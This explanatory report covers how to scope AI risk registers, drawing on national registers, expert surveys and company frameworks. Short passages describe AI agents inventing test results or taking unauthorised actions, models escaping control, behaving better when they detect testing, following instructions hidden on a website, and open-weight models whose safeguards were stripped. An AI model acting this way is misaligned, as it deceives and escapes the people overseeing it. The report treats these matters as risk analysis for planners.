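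### The case for covering the whole world

A company that sells a voice tool over the internet may have an office in one country and customers in sixty. It can change the tool for all of them at once, so it has no good reason to limit its risk register to harm in its home country. If it did, it could release a risky feature abroad first and the register would show no increase in risk.

Fraud in general already crosses borders. Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes an operation against scams that exploit people's trust, with or without AI. The operation ran from January to April 2026 in 97 countries and territories and identified more than 142,000 victims. One of its tools was a system for quickly stopping payments between countries, which no national police force could run alone.

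Open-weight models are even harder to contain. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by Good Ancestors, a charity that works on long-term risks, cites research in which such models complied with under about 5% of dangerous requests as released, but about 95% after researchers removed their safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies once a model is released, so a country that bans it still faces attacks from people who downloaded it elsewhere.

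Saeri and colleagues note that cyberattacks, disinformation and competition between developers extend beyond any single country, while most current laws apply within only one. A worldwide register can record these risks in one place, but there may be nobody to assign them to, because no government or regulator has authority over the whole world.

### The case for a national or regional frame

The most obvious reason to limit a register to one country is that a government has more legal power at home than abroad. A minister can act on an entry about her own country's hospitals by changing a law or a budget. If an entry concerns a foreign developer's model, she may have only diplomacy or the threat of barring the model from her country's market. That threat is more effective if the market is large.

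The same system can also be more dangerous in one place than another. The voice tool described earlier read "fifteen" as "fifty" in a medicine leaflet. An Italian leaflet wouldn't produce that error, since *quindici* and *cinquanta* sound nothing alike, but the tool might confuse *sessanta* (sixty) with *settanta* (seventy). A register based on English tests would list the wrong error for Italy. The problem is worse for languages with few speakers if the company hasn't tested the tool in them at all.

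Infrastructure varies even within a country. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers. Each produces its own risk register. The UK Government says these registers reflect local priorities, such as satellite navigation in rural Cumbria, the financial system in London and cybersecurity for local services in Gloucestershire. An AI system that helps criminals attack banks would matter to all three areas, but the potential losses would be largest in London.

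A register limited to one country also shows gaps in that country's law. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) points out that Australia's infrastructure security law covers AI infrastructure only if that infrastructure serves the government or other critical infrastructure. This gap would hardly appear in a worldwide register, though Australia's parliament could close it on its own.

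### How the UK and the EU draw the line

The UK mostly follows the rule about where harm lands. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers risks that may directly affect the UK and its interests, including a nuclear miscalculation that involves neither the UK nor its allies. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, for the 2023 edition, scoring focuses primarily on domestic impacts even when the risk occurs abroad. If a cyberattack killed 5,000 people in another country and cut off British hospitals' medicines, its score would mainly reflect the loss of medicines. The foreign deaths would count only indirectly, for example through migration or damage to international relations.

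Scoring only domestic harm is reasonable for a document that helps British emergency planners decide what to stockpile. It would be a poor model for a country that exports AI, because that country could treat a dangerous product as safe if all the victims were abroad.

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on that market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A California developer with no office in Europe can therefore have duties under the Act, though those duties concern harm with a strong link to Europe.

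For many risks, the limit makes little difference. If a model can help a gang shut down a hospital in Nairobi, it can probably help one shut down a hospital in Lyon, so the developer has to assess the danger anyway. The limit matters for harms that are unlikely to happen in Europe. If a model gives safe medical advice in French and dangerous advice in Swahili, most of the victims will be in East Africa, and the developer could argue that the effect on the EU market is small.

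EU rules sometimes protect people outside the EU too. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes the "Brussels Effect", Anu Bradford's term for international companies adopting EU rules worldwide. That would help Swahili speakers if the company improved the whole model, but not if it only corrected the French answers. A company's own register should cover every language in which it sells the product.

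### Applying the UK's method to Australia

Australia has no public national risk assessment of its own. In August 2025, Good Ancestors published an attempt to fill part of the gap, the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, which applied the UK's method to AI. It asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats:

- Unreliable agents: an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, tries to do what the user wants and fails, perhaps inventing the results of a security test.
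- Unauthorised actions: an agent competently does something the user never wanted, such as breaking into a database while doing market research.
- Open-weight misuse: somebody strips the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
- Access to dangerous capabilities: a model gives more people the means to launch cyberattacks or build weapons.
- Loss of control: an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself.

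The experts rated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (roughly nine deaths or A$20 million in costs) in Australia within five years. They separately rated how bad the harm would be if it occurred, and whether existing government measures were adequate. In the table, "likely" means a chance of 55% or more, and "high impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs.

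| Threat | Experts who rated harm likely | Experts who expected high impact | Experts who rated current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts thought the most likely threats would usually do less damage. For loss of control, 54% expected a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that their top policy priority was still access to dangerous capabilities. They put its chance at 40% to 50% and its typical impact at one level below catastrophic.

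The Strategist article, which summarises the study, describes loss of control as comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, but the two likelihoods measure different things. The UK's 2026 register gives a 5% to 25% chance of one reasonable worst-case pandemic, in which up to half the population falls ill, and rates its impact as catastrophic. The Australian figure, the experts' 10% to 20%, is the chance of any harm from nine deaths upwards, so the chance of a catastrophe should be lower. The top impact band also has no upper limit, so it would include both a disaster that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 200,000.

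The periods also differ, because the UK assesses malicious risks over two years rather than five. At a constant rate, a 40% to 50% chance over five years is about 18% to 24% over two, which would move access to dangerous capabilities from the UK's highest likelihood score to its second highest. The risk is still serious, but it isn't as far above the UK's other entries as the five-year figure suggests.

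The finding about existing measures doesn't depend on any of this. Australia has a regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aviation, but the study found nobody responsible for general-purpose models. Greg Sadler, its lead author, compared leaving these risks to Australian businesses with telling drivers to install their own airbags. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, so it had a stake in the answer, but that alone can't easily explain a majority of 78% or more on every threat.

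The ratings are already partly out of date. In December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan that includes an AI safety institute, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025). Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* reports that the plan avoids the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government had previously proposed. The institute might have raised the experts' scores, and the lack of mandatory rules might have lowered them. A register that quotes the 93% should give the date of that figure.

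### What different lists contain

A drafter could copy any country's list of risks if all governments feared the same ones. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers nearly agree on four: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. Its evidence includes laws in Brazil and South Korea, guidance from the EU and India, and frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates.

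The evidence is uneven, and some of it comes from organisations other than governments, such as the Shanghai AI Lab and the Emirati company G42. The commentary mentions Brazil's law and India's guidance without saying which risks either covers, so it doesn't establish that those two governments share the list. It also calls loss of control the most debated of the four risks, although the heading describes all four as undisputed.

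The next table compares these four risks with three other lists. One is from the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires providers to search for risks it doesn't list.

| Risk | GCSP's shared list | EU Code of Practice | Australian study | Guide to the UK's 2026 register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Under dangerous capabilities and open-weight misuse | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Under dangerous capabilities | Yes, with or without AI |
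| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | As interference in democracy, new in 2026 |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; AI is a chronic risk |
| Unreliable AI agents | No | Only if the provider's search finds it | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | No | Only if the provider's search finds it | No | No |
| Losing access to foreign models | No | Only if the provider's search finds it | No | Only as reliance on global supply chains, a chronic risk |

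The last row matters most to countries that buy their AI from abroad. GCSP observes that India and many countries in the Global South focus on who has access to the most advanced models and on what terms. If a hospital in such a country used a foreign model for triage and the supplier withdrew it over a trade dispute, patients could suffer even though the model had never made a mistake. A drafter in San Francisco would be unlikely to think of this risk.

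The shared list is short partly because of its purpose. GCSP's commentary promotes a proposal for a global agreement on extreme risks, and argues for limiting the agreement to the four so that it can't be used to justify sweeping regulation. That limit is sensible for diplomats who need every major power to sign, but a list of only shared risks will omit those peculiar to one country. A national register should therefore treat the shared list as a minimum and add the country's own risks.

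### Rescaling a threshold for a smaller population

A severity threshold written for the world can't work unchanged in a small country. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues set the lower limit for "catastrophic" at a million deaths. In a country of 400,000 people, roughly the population of Iceland, even the death of every resident would fall below that limit.

One solution is to keep the same share of the population. A million people are about 0.0122% of the world's 8.2 billion, and the same share of 400,000 people is about 49.

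| Place | Approximate population | Deaths equal to the same share |
|---|---|---|
| Small country | 400,000 | 49 |
| Australia | 28 million | 3,400 |
| UK | 69 million | 8,400 |
| India | 1.47 billion | 180,000 |
| World | 8.2 billion | 1 million |

The financial threshold also needs to be scaled to the region's economy. The Delphi study's $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. If the small country produces $20 billion a year, the equivalent threshold is $20 million, and losses from one successful attack on its largest bank could exceed that.

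Drafters who borrow a foreign scale often forget to adjust it. The Australian study starts "catastrophic" at 1,000 deaths. An earlier UK register used the same threshold, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, but the UK has about two and a half times as many people, so the Australian equivalent would be about 400. The same label can also cover different death tolls. A "moderate" cyberattack in the UK register can kill up to 200 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, while in the Australian study "moderate" stops at 40 deaths and "significant" at 200.

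The best argument for proportional scaling is that a small country has less capacity to cope. If it has one large hospital with 20 intensive care beds, 49 people with severe poisoning would fill every bed. A large country could spread the same patients across a few hospitals. In a small country, the dead might also include a large part of a profession, such as half the anaesthetists.

The main objection to strict scaling is that a death is equally bad wherever it happens. Under strict scaling, 49 deaths in the small country would be a catastrophe, while 100,000 in India would not. A UN body that used the scaled ratings to divide a safety budget would treat one life in the small country as worth more than 3,000 in India. Scaling would also reward redrawing boundaries, because a government could get a disaster rated catastrophic by assessing it one province at a time.

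Both sides are right about different uses of the number. A national register's threshold decides what that country prepares for, so the country's capacity matters. A body comparing countries should count people. The best national threshold seems to be a share of the population or a fixed number, whichever is smaller. With the share above and a fixed limit of 1,000 deaths, the threshold would be 49 for the small country and 1,000 for both Australia and India. The fixed limit means that no country would have to wait for 180,000 deaths before calling something a catastrophe.

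Population is only a rough guide to capacity. A small country might reasonably set a higher figure than its population suggests if it can fly patients to a neighbour's hospitals, and a large country with few doctors might need a lower one.

### Where the people who write the lists live

Experts write many of the lists that drafters copy, and most of these experts seem to live in the same few places. The Delphi panel had 272 members from 37 countries, but 79% came from Europe or North America, which have less than a fifth of the world's people. About 57 came from everywhere else. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the risk with the fewest raters had 34. If those 34 had the same mix as the full panel, about seven came from outside Europe and North America.

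The recruitment method may have contributed. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through their own database and through referrals from other participants, and 163 completed the survey. Experts tend to recommend people they know, so a panel that starts with members from a few countries can easily stay concentrated in those countries. The team acknowledges that the panel doesn't perfectly represent the world's experts.

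The panel's regional mix doesn't show that its ratings are too high or too low. A Kenyan and a Canadian expert might give the same estimate for a biological attack, since both rely on much the same research. But the mix could matter. As an invented example, suppose experts in Europe and North America gave a risk an 8% chance of catastrophe and all the other experts gave it 16%. The panel's average would be 9.7%, just under the study's 10% reference level. Weighting each group by population would raise the average above 14%, though even that figure would assume that a few experts can speak for billions of people.

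The list of risks may matter more than the panel. All the experts chose from the same 24 risks, so a danger missing from the list couldn't appear in the results, however varied the panel was. The list does cover part of the worry about access to foreign models, though, because its heading on concentrated power includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

Agreement between lists is weaker evidence when the same people helped write them. The Delphi study and the Australian study both rank dangerous capabilities at or near the top. Sadler, who led the Australian study, is also an author of the Delphi study, and Saeri contributed to the Australian one. A drafter shouldn't count the two studies as independent opinions.

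Some authors state whose point of view they take. Arda's taxonomy of twelve political risks is meant to capture AI's potential harms to liberal democracies, although he notes that many could occur under other systems. Someone drafting a register in a one-party state could still use his entries on disinformation, but might need to add a risk that his framing makes less prominent, such as the government using AI against its critics.

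A list can also miss what worries people in the country it covers. Good Ancestors says the community groups it talks to often react to AI first with concern about hacks and scams against older and vulnerable Australians. The five threats in its study apply equally to Canada or Japan, and none is about scams, though criminals could use an open-weight model to run them.

A local list isn't necessarily biased. People in Cumbria worry about satellite navigation because they live far apart, and an outsider who knew the area would probably share the concern. A drafter can test a borrowed list by asking people from the region to name the harms they expect before they see it. Any harm they name that isn't on the list is either a local risk or a gap in the original.

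## Writing and testing the scope statement

A scope statement records the six decisions so that someone who joins the organisation later can apply the same rules. One page is usually enough. For each decision, it needs the rule, the reason for it, the risks it leaves out and who deals with them instead. The example below is for the hospital, which now keeps one register for all the AI systems it uses, not just triage.

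- Purpose: to prevent serious harm to patients and staff from AI that the hospital uses.
- Keeper: the patient safety manager.
- Version and date: version 2, 4 January 2027.
- Changes since version 1: added mental injury, after complaints about a patient chatbot; removed nothing.
- Next review: 4 July 2027, or whenever the hospital adds or replaces a system.

| Decision | Rule | Reason | What it leaves out | Who covers that |
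|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm, and who acts | Patients and staff; one named owner per entry | The hospital owes them a duty of care | The hospital's own losses; possible suffering of AI systems | Finance director; nobody |
| Types of harm | Death, physical or mental injury, lost privacy, unfair treatment; a yearly search for others | Staff can recognise and record these | Patients' financial losses | Banks and police |
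| Severity | Serious harm to one person, or a leak of 100 records | The team can manage the 60 or so entries this produces | Small errors that couldn't lead to anything worse | Ward error logs |
| Causal reach | Harm that comes directly from AI the hospital uses | The hospital can change these systems or switch them off | Attacks on the power grid by criminals using AI | Emergency planning team |
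| Period | Systems in use during 2027; events by the end of 2029 | Contracts run for a year, but thieves may use stolen records later | Events after 2029 | The next version |
| Place | All the hospital's sites, wherever the supplier is | The hospital has no authority elsewhere | The same fault at other hospitals | Health ministry |

The reasons help a later reader notice when a rule is out of date. For example, if the hospital signs a five-year contract, part of the reason for the period it chose no longer holds, and somebody should reconsider the rule.

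The last column is the easiest to get wrong. "Health ministry" is only a guess until somebody at the ministry confirms that it tracks faults shared by several hospitals. The patient safety manager should ask, and write "nobody" if the answer is no.

The hospital also needs a list of what each system depends on. Its triage supplier may use another company's model, which runs in a third company's data centre. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list such dependencies when setting a scope, which creates blind spots where one company's product connects to another's. They mention one proposal, an "AI bill of materials", which the hospital could attach as a second page.

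### The tests that OpenAI and Meta use

Some AI companies combine several of the six decisions into a short list of tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has five tests, based partly on an earlier Meta policy. If a risk passes all five, OpenAI measures the relevant capability in each major new model and prepares safeguards.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has four tests. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced this version in April as a more rigorous replacement for the original policy.

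| Test | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the harm | The same, plus at least one scenario on that pathway that Meta can simulate |
| Measurable | A test of the model's capabilities can closely track the potential for harm | No separate test |
| Severe or catastrophic | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm, with no figure |
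| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, with those skills or at that cost using earlier tools, such as those of 2021 | The same, using today's tools without general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it by remedial action | The same |

The lists are more similar than they look, because Meta's requirement for a scenario it can simulate covers much of what OpenAI's "measurable" test covers.

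Help with nuclear weapons is a serious risk that fails OpenAI's tests. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a research list, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. OpenAI still builds safeguards against dangerous questions about these weapons and checks that its models refuse them. But a risk can fail the "measurable" test because it is hard to study, even if it could kill many people. Leaving out such a risk makes sense in a policy where a test result can halt a model's development. In a register, a severe risk that nobody can measure still needs an entry, with "unknown" in the likelihood column.

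OpenAI also dropped persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters. It argued that many of the solutions lie with society as a whole, and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In 2026, it brought harmful manipulation back into scope in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the company now has two scopes for two purposes. Although the newer framework covers manipulation, it still has no capability levels for it, and OpenAI calls its approach to the risk exploratory.

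Meta's tests would probably exclude a gradual concentration of power. Suppose a government replaces its officials, police and soldiers with AI over ten years, until it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. People wouldn't feel the full harm at once, and it wouldn't be irremediable in the early years, when voters or courts could still reverse it. By the time it becomes irremediable, the people who would have to act may have lost the power to do so. A drafter who copies this test should therefore ask whether a harm could become irremediable, not just whether it already is.

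Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and says that other safety and integrity processes deal with them. That answer would be an incomplete entry in the last column of the hospital's template because it doesn't name the process that covers each risk.

The "net new" test excludes fewer harms than its name suggests. Scams existed long before AI, but a model that makes them much cheaper can pass because the test considers cost. Meta's current list includes large-scale fraud and scams. The test is better at excluding harms that AI causes at about the same rate as people do, such as biased decisions in hospitals.

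Meta and OpenAI apply nearly the same scope tests but reach different answers. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Meta treats this as a route to catastrophe and includes it in its main list, under loss of control. OpenAI puts similar behaviour, which it calls sandbagging, on its research list. Meta's choice partly reflects how it defines the outcome. It counts the failure of an important control, such as the ability to monitor a model, and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. This is a practical way to include a severe risk when nobody can simulate how it would kill people.

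### A register for AI agents

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for organisations that use AI agents. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. Each risk in their register must have three parts:

- An element of the system that gives rise to the risk. This can be one of four components (such as the model's memory), three design features (such as access controls) or 13 capabilities (such as running code or making payments).
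- A failure mode. The agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or one of its tools or resources malfunctions.
- A hazard. There are four for security, such as data breaches, and five for safety, such as discriminatory content.

One example is an agent that reads a malicious website and follows instructions hidden there. The element is internet access, the failure mode is manipulation, and the result could be any of the hazards.

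Combining the lists gives 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 possibilities. Khoo and colleagues note that some make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. They suggest keeping only those that academic research or industry case studies support, and they cite a real example or a study for every risk in their draft register.

The framework misses the serious risk that an agent will harm people by doing exactly what its owner wants. For example, a company could tell its sales agent to pressure confused elderly customers into expensive contracts. The framework's hazards include fraud, but none of its three failure modes fits this case, because the agent hasn't failed, nobody has tricked it and its tools all work. An organisation that borrows the framework could add a fourth mode, "works as intended but harms others".

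The evidence rule keeps a register from filling with fanciful risks. However, agents are new, so some failures will happen for the first time in an organisation that followed this rule. A compromise is to keep a short watch list of risks that have a credible pathway but no published case, and to search for new evidence at each review.

### What SaferAI found in twelve company frameworks

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, so companies could improve substantially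 just by copying each other.

Risk identification, the part of the assessment closest to scope, had a median of 16%. One criterion is whether a company justifies excluding a risk. OpenAI's explanations for dropping persuasion and moving nuclear weapons are such justifications, because readers can examine the reasons and disagree with them.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to focus on fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lack a process for detecting other threats. The current version of Meta's framework does commit the company to periodic workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes. But any outcome found this way must still pass the four tests, and a newly discovered danger is the least likely to have a scenario that anyone can simulate.

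The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they involve subjective judgment. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment, so other experts might have chosen different criteria. These weaknesses don't make it likely that the companies search thoroughly for unknown risks but left this out of their documents.

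Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators can check whether a company kept a promise like "we will assess every risk of more than 50 deaths", but not one like "we may consider severe risks as appropriate". A law that penalises broken promises may therefore need to specify the minimum that a company must promise.

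The 18% figure is for frameworks as they stood in 2025. Meta has a new version, OpenAI has a second framework, and Google DeepMind (2025) updated the announcement of its framework in April 2026 to add "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. These revisions could raise or lower the scores. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened companies' commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a change log. The hospital's template therefore has a line for changes, including anything removed.

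### Twelve risks under three scopes

A drafter can test a scope statement by applying it to a varied list of risks. The next two tables show this test for a frontier AI developer, the hospital and a national government. The hospital uses the rules in its template. The developer and the government use the invented rules below, and count all the harm caused by events in the worst plausible year.

| Decision | Frontier developer | National government |
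|---|---|---|
| Whose harm | People | People |
| Types | Death, physical injury and financial loss | Any |
| Severity | 1,000 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses | 200 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in losses, or lasting harm to the health, rights or livelihoods of 100,000 people |
| Causal reach | Direct effects of its own models | Direct effects, plus job loss and concentration of power |
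| Period | Events within five years | Events within five years |
| Place | Worldwide | Harm inside the country |

The cases are invented too. The criminals and employers in them use the developer's models. Unless otherwise stated, the harm would occur inside the country and could happen within a year. For each excluded risk, the table gives one rule that excludes it, though other rules may also do so.

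| Candidate | Developer | Hospital | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack: 50,000 people die, three years after a group gets a model's help | In | Out: reach | In |
| Grid cyberattack: a week-long blackout kills 400 people and costs $20 billion | In | Out: reach | In |
| Loss of control: a model escapes its developer and disrupts food supplies, killing 5,000 people | In | Out: reach | In |
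| Biased triage: the hospital's system under-ranks patients who speak little English, and two die in a year | Out: severity | In | Out: severity |
| Patient-data leak: the hospital's AI supplier exposes 20,000 records, and criminals blackmail some of the patients | Out: severity | In | Out: severity |
| Voice-clone fraud: 2 million people lose $2,000 each | In | Out: type | In |
| Job loss: companies replace 300,000 call-centre workers | Out: reach | Out: type | In |
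| Concentration of power: over ten years, AI lets a few officials rule without public support | Out: type | Out: type | Out: period |
| Data-centre emissions: one year's emissions eventually kill 300 people, five of them inside the country | Out: severity | Out: reach | Out: place |
| Dependence on companions: 200,000 people become so attached to chatbots that their mental health suffers lasting damage | Out: type | Out: reach | In |
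| Vendor outage: the triage system stops for a day and one patient dies | Out: severity | In | Out: severity |
| Possible suffering of AI systems | Out: whose harm | Out: whose harm | Out: whose harm |
| Total in | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The hospital's register shares no entries with the other two. This is acceptable because the hospital can do little about biological weapons, and the government shouldn't have to track an outage at one hospital.

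The gaps between the registers are more worrying. Three of the twelve risks are missing from every register, even though each organisation could defend its own rules. These are concentration of power, emissions and the possible suffering of AI systems. Nobody would notice the gaps by reading one register at a time. An environmental regulator may already deal with the emissions, in which case the government only has to name that regulator in the last column of its scope statement.

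Concentration of power is missing from the register because of a drafting error. The government included the risk by name in its rule on causal reach, but then excluded it by setting a five-year period. When a drafter includes a risk by name, somebody should check that it also passes the other five rules.

### Changing one decision at a time

The government's register starts with six entries. Each row below changes one rule and leaves the others alone.

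| Decision | Change | Gained | Lost | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm | Add AI systems | None | None | 6 |
| Types | Include only death, physical injury and financial loss | None | Companions | 5 |
| Severity | Lower the threshold to serious harm to one person | Biased triage, data leak, outage, emissions | None | 10 |
| Severity | Count each incident separately instead of the whole year | None | Fraud, job loss, companions | 3 |
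| Causal reach | Include direct effects only | None | Job loss | 5 |
| Period | Extend from five years to fifteen | Concentration of power | None | 7 |
| Period | Shorten from five years to one | None | Biological attack | 5 |
| Place | Include harm abroad from systems inside the country | Emissions | None | 7 |

Counting each incident separately halves the register, leaving only the three sudden disasters, even though the thresholds stay at 200 deaths and $1 billion. A drafter might see the counting rule as a technical detail and copy it from a state law without discussion.

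Adding AI systems to the rule on whose harm counts has no effect on its own, because the severity threshold is still measured in dollars and numbers of people. The government would have to change both rules, or list the risk separately, without a score. A drafter who made only the first change could mistakenly believe that the register covered AI welfare.

These counts depend on the choice of the twelve candidate risks. Lowering the severity threshold adds four entries here because the list includes three risks to a single hospital, and a real government's register could gain thousands. The exercise is therefore worth repeating with risks from the organisation's own work, including several that people have argued about.

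### Signs of a bad scope

If two drafters apply the same scope statement and get different registers, the wording is probably too loose. To check, the organisation can give two people the same 20 candidates, mostly borderline ones, and have them sort the list separately. Suppose they agree on 16, or 80%. If each person puts half the candidates in, they would agree on about 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

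(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four disagreements are more useful than the score because each one points to a rule that needs a clearer definition or an example. After rewriting the rules, the organisation should test them on new candidates, since everyone will remember the answers to the old ones.

Vague words are a common cause of disagreement between drafters. Meta's cybersecurity outcomes include "significant financial loss", which one drafter might read as $10 million and another as $10 billion. Stelling and colleagues found that every company they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

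Two honest drafters can also agree on wording that a dishonest one could exploit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that organisations may try to game thresholds and definitions to reduce the burden of regulation. To find such loopholes, the drafters can ask a third person to argue for excluding the worst risks on the list, using only the words of the scope statement. If she can exclude the biological attack from the developer's register by calling it "indirect", the rule on causal reach needs another sentence.

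A large "other" category suggests that the headings don't fit the risks. If 15 of the hospital's 60 entries are under "other", somebody should read them together and look for what they share. Five might concern patients who became distressed after talking to a chatbot, which would justify a new heading. There is no correct size for the category, but it shouldn't be larger than most of the named headings. An empty "other" category can also mean that drafters are forcing risks into headings where nobody will look for them. To test for this, a colleague can refile 20 entries without seeing their original headings.

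Entries without owners may mean that the scope is wider than the organisation's authority. Counting blank owner cells will miss some of these entries, since a drafter can fill the cell with "the AI team". A better test is to phone each named owner and ask what the risk is, what they are doing about it and whether they could stop the system today. If most of the entries that fail this test involve risks that start outside the organisation, the rule on causal reach is probably too wide, or another body needs to take those entries over. If the failures are spread across the register, the problem may be poor management rather than the scope.

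Ownership is weak at the top of many AI companies too. The median company in SaferAI's assessment scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Meta's current framework makes the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for managing catastrophic risk. They have plenty of authority, but they also assign each model's risk level and can approve its release, so someone outside that chain should check their entries.

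The last sign is an incident that matches no entry. The AI Incident Database gives a drafter plenty of cases to try. The hospital could draw 50 at random and sort them into three groups:

- The incident matches an entry.
- A written rule excludes it.
- It matches no entry, and no rule excludes it.

The third group contains the incidents the register missed. If there are six, 12% of the sample, the hospital should add the missing entries and ask why nobody thought of them. If there are none, the register may still have gaps. With no misses in a random sample of 50, misses could still make up as much as about 6% of the database, at 95% confidence.

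The second group also deserves attention. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up about 15% of the database's incidents, so seven or eight of the 50 would probably be of this kind. The hospital's rule on types excludes most of them, which is reasonable if banks and police do cover them. But if several involve criminals impersonating doctors to take patients' money, the hospital might decide to include patients' financial losses in its scope.

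An organisation's own incidents are an even better test. After a security incident involving Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Although this gap was in monitoring, the keeper of a risk register can respond in the same way, by adding the incident and widening the scope rule that excluded it.

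An incident database can't show whether a scope covers disasters that haven't happened yet. A register could match all 50 sampled incidents and still have no entry for a biological attack or a loss of control, so the drafter also has to check the register against a published taxonomy.
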